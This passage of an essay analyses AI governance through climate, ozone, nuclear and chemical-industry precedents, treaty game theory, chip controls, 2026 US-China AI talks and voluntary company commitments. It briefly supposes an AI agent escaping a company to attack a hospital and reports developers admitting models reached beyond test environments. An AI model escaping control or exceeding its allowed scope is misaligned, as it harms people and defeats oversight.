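For workers, the proposals include wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and has to take a lower-paid one. If the old job paid $60,000, the new one pays $40,000 and the insurance covers half the gap, the worker gets $10,000 a year for a limited time. The United States once offered this to some older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Officials first had to certify that trade had caused the job loss. Certifying that AI had caused it would be even harder, since an employer can cut staff for several reasons at once.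 A scheme that ignores the cause of the job loss would avoid this problem but would cost more.

All three proposals are reasonable ways to share the gains from AI and reduce its harms, but they have a serious weakness as a strategy for safety. Germany and Spain weakened opposition to climate policy by compensating the people who would lose from it. The essay's proposals would mostly compensate people who lose from AI itself, which would weaken opposition to AI rather than to limits on it. A town whose school depends on a data centre's taxes has a reason to resist limits on AI, just as mining towns resisted limits on coal.

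A public fund that shares AI revenue with citizens could also give them a reason to oppose strict rules, depending on its design. If citizens receive a cheque each year from that year's AI revenue, any rule that slows the industry cuts their income. Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies abroad, so its fund would keep paying if the oil stopped. An AI fund that spread its investments well beyond AI would leave voters freer to support strict rules.

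### Who would gain and lose from slower or safer AI

People often treat slower and safer development as one cause, but they would create different winners and losers.

| Group | If development slows | If safety rules tighten |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading developers** | Lose revenue and perhaps their lead | Pay to comply, but may win trust and face fewer rivals |
| **Developers further behind** | Gain time to catch up, if limits apply only to the most advanced models | Lose most where costs are the same for every company |
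| **Chipmakers and builders of data centres** | Lose orders | Notice little change |
| **Workers whose jobs AI could do** | Gain time to adapt | Gain little, unless the rules cover workplaces |
| **Patients waiting for new treatments** | Lose | Lose a little where tests delay useful models |
| **Hospitals, banks and utilities** | Gain time to repair weak systems, but wait longer for useful tools | Gain protection from attacks |
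| **Auditors, insurers and testing companies** | Notice little change | Gain customers |

The groups that would lose most from a slowdown in AI are few, rich and well organised. Those who would gain are scattered, and the largest group, the people spared a catastrophe, would never know they had been spared. Workers are the most promising exception, because each has a lot to lose if AI takes their job. But they want protection from AI that works well enough to replace them, whereas safety advocates mostly fear AI that goes wrong, so a law that satisfies one group may do nothing for the other.

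Stricter safety rules have better prospects because their costs are smaller, some developers accept them, and auditors and insurers would have a commercial reason to defend them. These supporters are still much weaker than the solar industry became. Solar companies profited when coal declined because they sold a substitute for it, whereas the companies that would sell safer AI are mostly the ones that sell AI now. Legislators could strengthen the coalition by first requiring independent testing, which would create businesses that depend on the requirement. Those testing businesses would lobby to keep it, but they would have less reason to lobby for harder tests as long as developers choose and pay their own testers.

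## How states cooperate against a shared danger

A country can pass strict AI laws and still be harmed by a model trained abroad. Protection from such a model is a public good that states have to supply together, and no world government can make them contribute. Economists therefore ask which treaties states would keep purely out of self-interest. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such treaties usually attract few members and achieve the least when the gains from cooperation are largest.

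### A treaty among ten states

In a simple model, ten identical states can each act against a shared danger. Each state that acts loses 3.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone ends up 2.5 worse off. If all ten act, each receives 10 and loses 3.5, a net gain of 6.5. But whatever the others do, each state is 2.5 better off if it doesn't act. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

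Some of the states could sign a treaty whose members act only when doing so benefits them as a group. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* explains the usual test of whether a treaty will last, which comes from research on cartels. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
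|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because they don't act | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

A treaty both lasts and leads to action only if it has exactly four members. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting, because each would receive 3 and give up 3.5. The state that left would lose its gain of 0.5, so no member leaves. An outsider that joined the four would get 1.5 instead of 4, so none joins. If a treaty has five or more members, any of them can gain by leaving and still benefit from the others' efforts. If it has three, an outsider gains by joining. The four-member treaty gives the ten states a total gain of 26, compared with 65 if they all acted.

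Making action cheaper doesn't solve the problem. If acting cost 1.5, the stable treaty would have two members and the states would gain 17 out of a possible 85. If it cost 8.5, nine states would sign and gain 13.5 out of a possible 15. So a treaty that nearly every state signs may offer them little. According to VoxEU, climate negotiators have since confirmed Barrett's predictions "with depressing regularity".

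Other economists doubt that the result holds generally. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small treaties came from particular worked examples. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that treaties can be large, and can grow, if members cooperate only partially.

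The ten-state game shows one way this could happen. Suppose each member values a gain to another member at 30 per cent of a gain to itself. In a treaty of nine, each member would value its own action at 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, which is less than the action costs, so none would act. In a treaty of ten, each would value it at 3.7 and would act. If one of the ten left, the other nine would stop acting and the state that left would lose 6.5, so it stays. Members that care less about each other can therefore hold a larger treaty together, because they are quicker to stop acting when a state leaves. Real governments seem less ready to give up on a treaty. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the other members stayed.

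### When everyone has to act

Some public goods depend on whoever contributes least. Economists call these weakest-link goods, and the eradication of a disease is one example. While smallpox still circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the smallpox campaign during the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

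The game becomes this kind of problem if the good is worth 10 to each state, but only when all ten act. If the other nine act, the tenth gains 6.5 by joining them and nothing by refusing, so universal action is stable. If nobody else acts, a state that does so loses 3.5, so universal inaction is stable too. The states now need to trust each other rather than overcome a temptation to cheat. If a state thinks that each of the others will act with the same independent probability, it should act only if that probability is above 89 per cent. With two states instead of ten, the threshold is 35 per cent.

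A weakest-link good also gives rich states a reason to pay for poor ones. A state that values the good at only 2 would lose 1.5 by acting, so it would refuse, and the others would get no benefit. They could prevent this by contributing 0.17 each to cover that loss.

In *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (2021), a primer and literature review, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum similarly distinguish situations in which the collective interest conflicts with self-interest from those in which it doesn't. They consider government regulation, markets and self-organisation by communities as possible solutions. AI safety includes both kinds of situation. Preventing the release of models that help people build pathogens is close to a weakest-link good, because one careless developer could be enough to undo everyone else's efforts. Few states now have developers that could release such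 a model, which makes trust easier, but the number will rise if training becomes cheaper.

### A prize for getting ahead

A country that ignores AI safety rules might gain a military or commercial lead, whereas no country stood to gain from keeping smallpox. Suppose a state that races ahead while the others act wins a private prize, and that states split the prize if several race. A lone racer gives up the 6.5 it would get by acting, so racing is the better choice if the prize is above 6.5. With a prize of 8, all ten states race and each can expect only 0.8, though each could have had 6.5 if all had acted.

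A smaller prize leaves universal action stable but makes it harder to reach. In the two-state version, with a prize of 5, each state must be 80 per cent confident that the other will act, up from 35 per cent with the larger prize.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level, s, is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. It ranges from 0, where the team is as happy for the rival to win as to win itself, to 1, where it considers the rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

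Consider two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. This gives it a chance of about s − Δ of a victory worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a chance of s of an outcome worth 1 − e. It will overtake if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

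Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race to develop AI and found that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowing more about one's own capability and everyone else's. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can tell that the cut would make a victory more dangerous but not whether it would win the race. Inspection need not add to this danger, because inspectors can report whether a developer follows the rules without revealing how capable its models are. They also assume that safety always slows a team down and that the first team wins everything. Neither has to be true, and the danger is smaller if they are false.

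### Thresholds in the laboratory

States that fear a common catastrophe might cooperate better than these models suggest. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested this with groups of six people in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each person had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

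Half of the groups that faced the 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. Groups at 10 per cent had little reason to pay, because a player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20, while players in a group that pays nothing keep €36 on average. At 50 per cent the two choices are worth the same. At 90 per cent, paying nothing leaves each player with only €4 on average, yet half of the groups still failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups that faced a high risk missed the target by a small margin, so they paid without gaining protection.

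Inequality adds a further difficulty. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version of the game but gave players different starting sums, between €20 and €60. The poorer players bore an unfairly large share of the effort.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew about the target their group had to reach to avoid a loss. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten tokens at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Each token the group bought paid every player €0.05. In one version, every player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 tokens. In another, the target was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and players learned what it was only after deciding how many tokens to buy.

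Players were almost certain to cooperate when they knew the target, whether or not they knew the size of the loss, but cooperation collapsed when the target was uncertain. The difference comes from the payoffs. If a group is about to reach a known target of 150, a player who holds back one €1 token saves €1 but loses €15.05. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra token in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who buys the token, so with the usual €0.05 return, the player gets €0.20 for €1. The same token is worth €2 to the group, so the players are back in a prisoners' dilemma.

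By the same arithmetic, a €1 token is worth contributing only if the possible targets span fewer than about 16 tokens, for example from 143 to 157. In a 2014 follow-up study, Barrett and Dannenberg did find a threshold. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range of possible targets was narrow, but almost never when it was wide.

For AI, nobody knows at what level of capability loss of control becomes likely, or whether there is a single such level. If the experiments are a guide, learning where the danger begins would do more to help states cooperate than learning how terrible it would be. States can also set a limit by treaty, such as a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. But exceeding such a limit doesn't in itself cause a catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe won't make states comply. Players in the experiments risked only a few euros, could see what others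 had paid, and had no prize to win by defecting, so governments racing to build AI would probably find it harder to cooperate.

### Ozone, Kyoto and the bomb

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known success. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it, and the world had phased out CFCs by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. *Earth stewardship* attributes this success partly to the threat of trade restrictions on countries that did not join.

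A trade threat can change the outcome of the ten-state game. In the original version, joining an active treaty leaves a state 2.5 worse off on balance. Suppose that an outsider now loses 0.5 in trade for every member. An outsider that faces four members loses 2, so it stays out. One that faces six loses 3, so it joins, which increases the loss for those still outside. Treaties of four and ten members are now both stable, and reaching the larger one requires getting past six members. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly find that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which states want to do what enough of the others do. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled,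 had ratified it.

It also helped that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The fund that members set up in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs helped too, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. But Montreal was also an easy case. An official American study found that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did so. In the terms of the game, the United States had a cost below 1, so it did not face a dilemma.

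The Kyoto Protocol had none of these advantages. Its first round of targets required 35 countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from their 1990 level, according to the university course *Lecture Notes 3*. Developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such arrangement before the talks ended, and the president never asked it to ratify the treaty. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* states that a climate treaty has to give countries reasons to join with deep commitments, remain members, and comply. The United States never joined Kyoto, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target. A country that missed its target would receive a stricter one in the next round, but it could refuse to take part in that round. The Senate vote also fits the theory that fights within countries decide climate policy, so Kyoto's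 failure isn't clear evidence for Barrett's model.

Nuclear weapons look more like the game with a prize, because a state with a secret bomb could gain a great deal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states kept their weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise by tracking nuclear material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. The agency assumes that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for one weapon, so its inspectors measure stocks, seal containers and install cameras.

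Inspection can deter cheating without catching every cheat. If the prize is 8 and a state expects to lose it if caught, the state will prefer to cooperate once the chance of detection exceeds 19 per cent. But inspectors must catch the state before it wins, which is why the IAEA worries about speed as well as accuracy.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspections are only part of the reason, since countries such as West Germany and Japan relied on American protection and had less need of their own bombs. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

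### Which of these conditions AI meets

| Condition | Montreal | Kyoto | Non-proliferation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staying out is costly** | Yes, through lost trade | No | Often, through sanctions and lost technology | Possible, through chips and markets |
| **States have a good alternative** | Substitutes for CFCs | Few in 1997 | Allies' protection, civilian nuclear power | Existing models, but only for some uses |
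| **Rich states pay poor ones** | Yes, from 1990 | A little, through projects that earned credits | Technical help | Hardly at all |
| **Outsiders can check compliance** | Yes, there were few producers | Mostly | Yes, for declared material | Partly |
| **The prize for cheating is small** | Yes | Moderate | No | Probably not |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies make, and large data centres are hard to hide. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check the snapshots against what the developer had declared, though no rival countries have tried this with each other.

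The comparison between AI chips and uranium has limits. Bomb-grade uranium has few uses besides weapons, whereas the same chip can train a dangerous model or recommend films. Developers also keep finding ways to train similar models with fewer chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to act during training. Companies can also rent chips instead of owning them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

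American chip controls also have a different purpose from nuclear inspection. They are meant to keep the United States ahead, so China has no reason to help them work and a strong reason to make its own chips. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If China catches up, the United States will lose the threat of withholding chips, which could have made a shared agreement attractive.

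Control over chips is a weakest-link good, only as strong as the least strict supplier, and each supplier can earn money by selling what the others hold back. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that export controls were his country's own decision, and he opposed an American bill to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

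### Clubs and framework conventions

In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed applying the Montreal Protocol's trade threat to climate change. Members of a "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff would punish outsiders without costing members much, so members would be willing to impose it. In his simulations, a tariff of a few per cent could sustain a large club if the carbon price was about $25 a tonne, but at $100 a tonne even a 10 per cent tariff attracted few members.

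Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, whose regulation met common standards. Certified countries would not sell specialised chips to uncertified ones or import goods that those countries had made with the help of AI. The idea suits small and medium-sized countries well, because they need foreign chips and customers. It suits China and the United States less well, because each could lead its own club, and having two rival clubs may not reduce a weakest-link danger at all. The import ban would also be hard to enforce once countries use AI to make almost everything.

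In a framework convention, states first agree only on a general aim and a way to keep meeting, then add protocols with specific duties. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol in two years. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol, which did not take effect until 2005. These records suggest that the format matters less than whether members want a strict protocol. In 2024, researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature the same year, but it deals mainly with human rights and democracy and exempts national security.

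### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other treaties to ask whether one body should coordinate AI policy. A central body can stop rules from contradicting each other. The ozone treaty, for example, encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members agreed to phase those down only in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. A central body can also influence other fields. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Centralisation also saves small countries and charities money, because they can send people to one set of meetings instead of dozens.

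Central institutions are slow to create, however, and negotiations take longer as more states join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues think agreement on AI could be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the others and companies know more than governments. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit later attempts.

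The hardest choice is between many members and strict rules. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement limited its legal duties so that the US president could join without Senate approval. Splitting AI governance across several treaties might let a powerful state accept some, such as one on testing standards for autonomous weapons, and refuse others. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether existing institutions start to coordinate on their own.

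More recent research favours several groups over one, at least for some goods. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* models states that belong to overlapping coalitions and finds more cooperation than in a single coalition. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* adapted Milinski's game for nine players with a target of €180. It compared undivided groups with groups split into three teams of three, and reports better results for the smaller teams, though each arrangement had only ten or twelve groups. In both studies the good depended on total contributions, so one careless member could not undo the work of the rest. Dispersed institutions look suitable for sharing safety research or agreeing on technical standards, but less so for keeping the most dangerous models from spreading.

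### Diplomacy on AI since 2023

Governments cooperating on AI have so far chosen wide participation and weak obligations. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. The changing names reflect how safety lost its central place. None of the summits produced a binding commitment.

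The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created alongside the scientific panel, met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. It is open to every state, but it is for discussion, and its co-chairs write a summary instead of negotiating a text. The two leading AI powers disagree about how much authority the UN should have. China wants the UN to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

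The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). China's commerce ministry counts a session during trade talks in September as the first (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for each side to tell the other about incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The next session was due on 27 November, with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent leading the process (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

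The incident channel is probably the most useful part. If an AI agent that escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, both governments would want China to know that it wasn't an act of war. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on and employ technical staff to do it. A week and a half before the November session, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

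Nuclear accidents offer a precedent for reporting AI incidents to other states. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states adopted a convention that requires early notice of accidents whose radiation could cross a border. A government that doesn't report such an accident can expect its neighbours to detect the radiation, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. A similar agreement for AI should work best for incidents that other states would discover anyway. Few AI incidents would leave such a clear trace abroad, so a government might not report one that embarrassed it.

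The dialogue does much less to reduce the reward for getting ahead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team has the least room to take safety precautions when its lead is narrow and the teams are hostile. McGuire also thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

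After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this, and TechRadar reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. A promise that nobody can check does little to restrain a government that could get a faster army by breaking it. Officers on each side who want to keep humans in charge may still be able to cite the promise in support of their position.

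Testing may be a better subject for the next talks. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article, proposes that the United States and China discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent said he expects the two countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each country benefits if the other's developers catch dangerous flaws, whichever country is ahead. They could share testing methods but not the scores, which would avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in knowing exactly how advanced a rival is.

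The talks are vulnerable because they are part of trade negotiations. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. In August 2022, China suspended its climate talks with the United States for three months after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, though the visit had nothing to do with the climate. If a similar dispute closed the incident channel, the two governments would lose it when they are most likely to think a mistaken attack was deliberate.

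## Pledges, prices, caps and liability

Once governments agree that a danger is real, they need a way to change how countries and companies behave. They can ask for promises, put a price on the harmful activity, cap it, make whoever causes harm pay for it, or require reports. Promises are the easiest to get, and both climate diplomacy and AI governance have relied on them heavily.

### Paris and its results

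Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and must set a more ambitious one every five years. Experts and other governments review the country's reports on its progress. This arrangement, called pledge and review, obliges a country to have a target but not to meet it, and the committee that oversees compliance has no power to punish. Its designers hoped that easy terms would persuade every country to join, and that publicity and the example of others would then lead countries to raise their targets.

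Nearly every state joined, though many were slow to submit their latest targets. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced a 2035 target by the September 2025 deadline, Health Policy Watch reported. By the end of August 2026, the new pledges covered 154 parties, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026).

The targets are far too low to meet the agreement's goals. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the latest annual review by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). If every country met its target, emissions would fall from their 2025 level by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. The path that would exceed 1.5°C by the least requires cuts of 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035.

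A rough comparison suggests that weak climate pledges are a larger problem than broken ones. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fully meeting the pledges would reduce this to 2.6°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Keeping the promises would therefore prevent only 0.2°C of warming, and the world would still be well above 2°C. Many countries are also falling short of what they promised. A column in The Irish Times notes that fewer than half of the G20 countries are on track to close the gap between their policies and their 2030 pledges.

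The United States left the agreement in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had estimated that this would cancel about 0.1 degrees of the apparent progress from new pledges. In 2026 the gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would achieve shrank, mainly because UNEP had removed the American pledge from the total, so measuring only broken promises would have made the withdrawal look like progress. American emissions had risen by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

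The outlook has improved somewhat since 2015, when projections were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming (Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*). It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the Paris Agreement. Solar panels cost over 90 per cent less than in 2008, when forecasters expected a fall of 25 to 40 per cent, and German subsidies and Chinese factories had made them much cheaper before the agreement.

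UNEP can calculate these gaps because countries mostly state their targets in tonnes, and outsiders can estimate emissions from the fuel a country burns. Most of the promises AI companies make have no numerical targets.

### An industry that promised to improve

The American chemical industry is a closer comparison because its promises came from companies. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans blamed the whole industry. The share with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. In 1989 the chemical companies' association launched such a code, Responsible Care, which had more than 100 management practices. Members were to reduce pollution continually, but each company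 decided by how much. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories have to file, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members at any one time. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

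Companies that were dirtier than others in their industry were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference wasn't statistically significant in a stricter test that relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, with weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

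Toxic releases across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. A spokesman could have cited that accurate figure as evidence of the programme's success, and only the comparison with non-members shows why this would be misleading. King and Lenox mention a more favourable interpretation, that Responsible Care made companies outside it improve by drawing attention to them.

They attribute the result to opportunism. If an association can't keep bad companies out, those companies will join to look respectable, and if it can't check what members do, some will adopt the code only on paper. Because good and bad companies are both members, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones behave responsibly.

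Later research that accounted for which companies chose to join the programme found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it, but had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. The likely reason is that an explosion kills a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and makes the news, whereas a steady release mostly harms other people. If so, AI companies will probably keep promises about failures that embarrass them in front of customers much better than promises about dangers to strangers.

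King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders". They contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear operators, whose own inspection body had the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a plant. Voluntary codes can also lead to law. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, write that Responsible Care had much in common with the accident-prevention duties that Congress soon imposed on companies handling hazardous chemicals.

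### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

Biologists have a better record, though it dates from a time when little money was at stake. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous experiments.

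The purely voluntary phase lasted less than two years. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology research, issued guidelines, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments showed no sign of danger. This makes Asilomar hard to judge as a safety measure, because nobody found out whether the precautions would have contained a real hazard. Critics point out that the organisers kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, and that many participants hoped to prevent legislation.

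In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter similar to Berg's, calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause. Berg and his colleagues had asked others to join them in stopping work that they wanted to do themselves, whereas most people who signed the 2023 letter weren't training such systems. One signatory, Elon Musk, was setting up a company to train them.

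### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, on subjects including testing, cybersecurity and marking AI-generated images. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave each company a point for every indicator it had met by the end of 2024, according to its own published documents.

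The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. A company has good reasons not to describe how it secures its models, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. Some of those with a zero for security hardly build models of their own. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either, because a company may have been doing the same things anyway, and there is no comparison group like the non-members in the chemical study. Wang and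 colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since the White House created no way to monitor what companies did.

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 were more specific. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, later graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could keep its promise by publishing a framework, even one that scored 8 per cent.

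On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, and it followed admissions by three of the signatories that their models had reached beyond test environments (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Responsible Care also came from an industry whose accidents had damaged its reputation.

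| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What companies promise** | Over 100 management practices | Eight commitments | Four layers of controls and audits |
| **Who checks** | Each company itself | Nobody | An auditor that the company hires |
| **Who receives the findings** | The trade association | The public, if the company publishes them | A committee of the company's board |
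| **Penalty for failure** | Expulsion, which the association never used | None | None |

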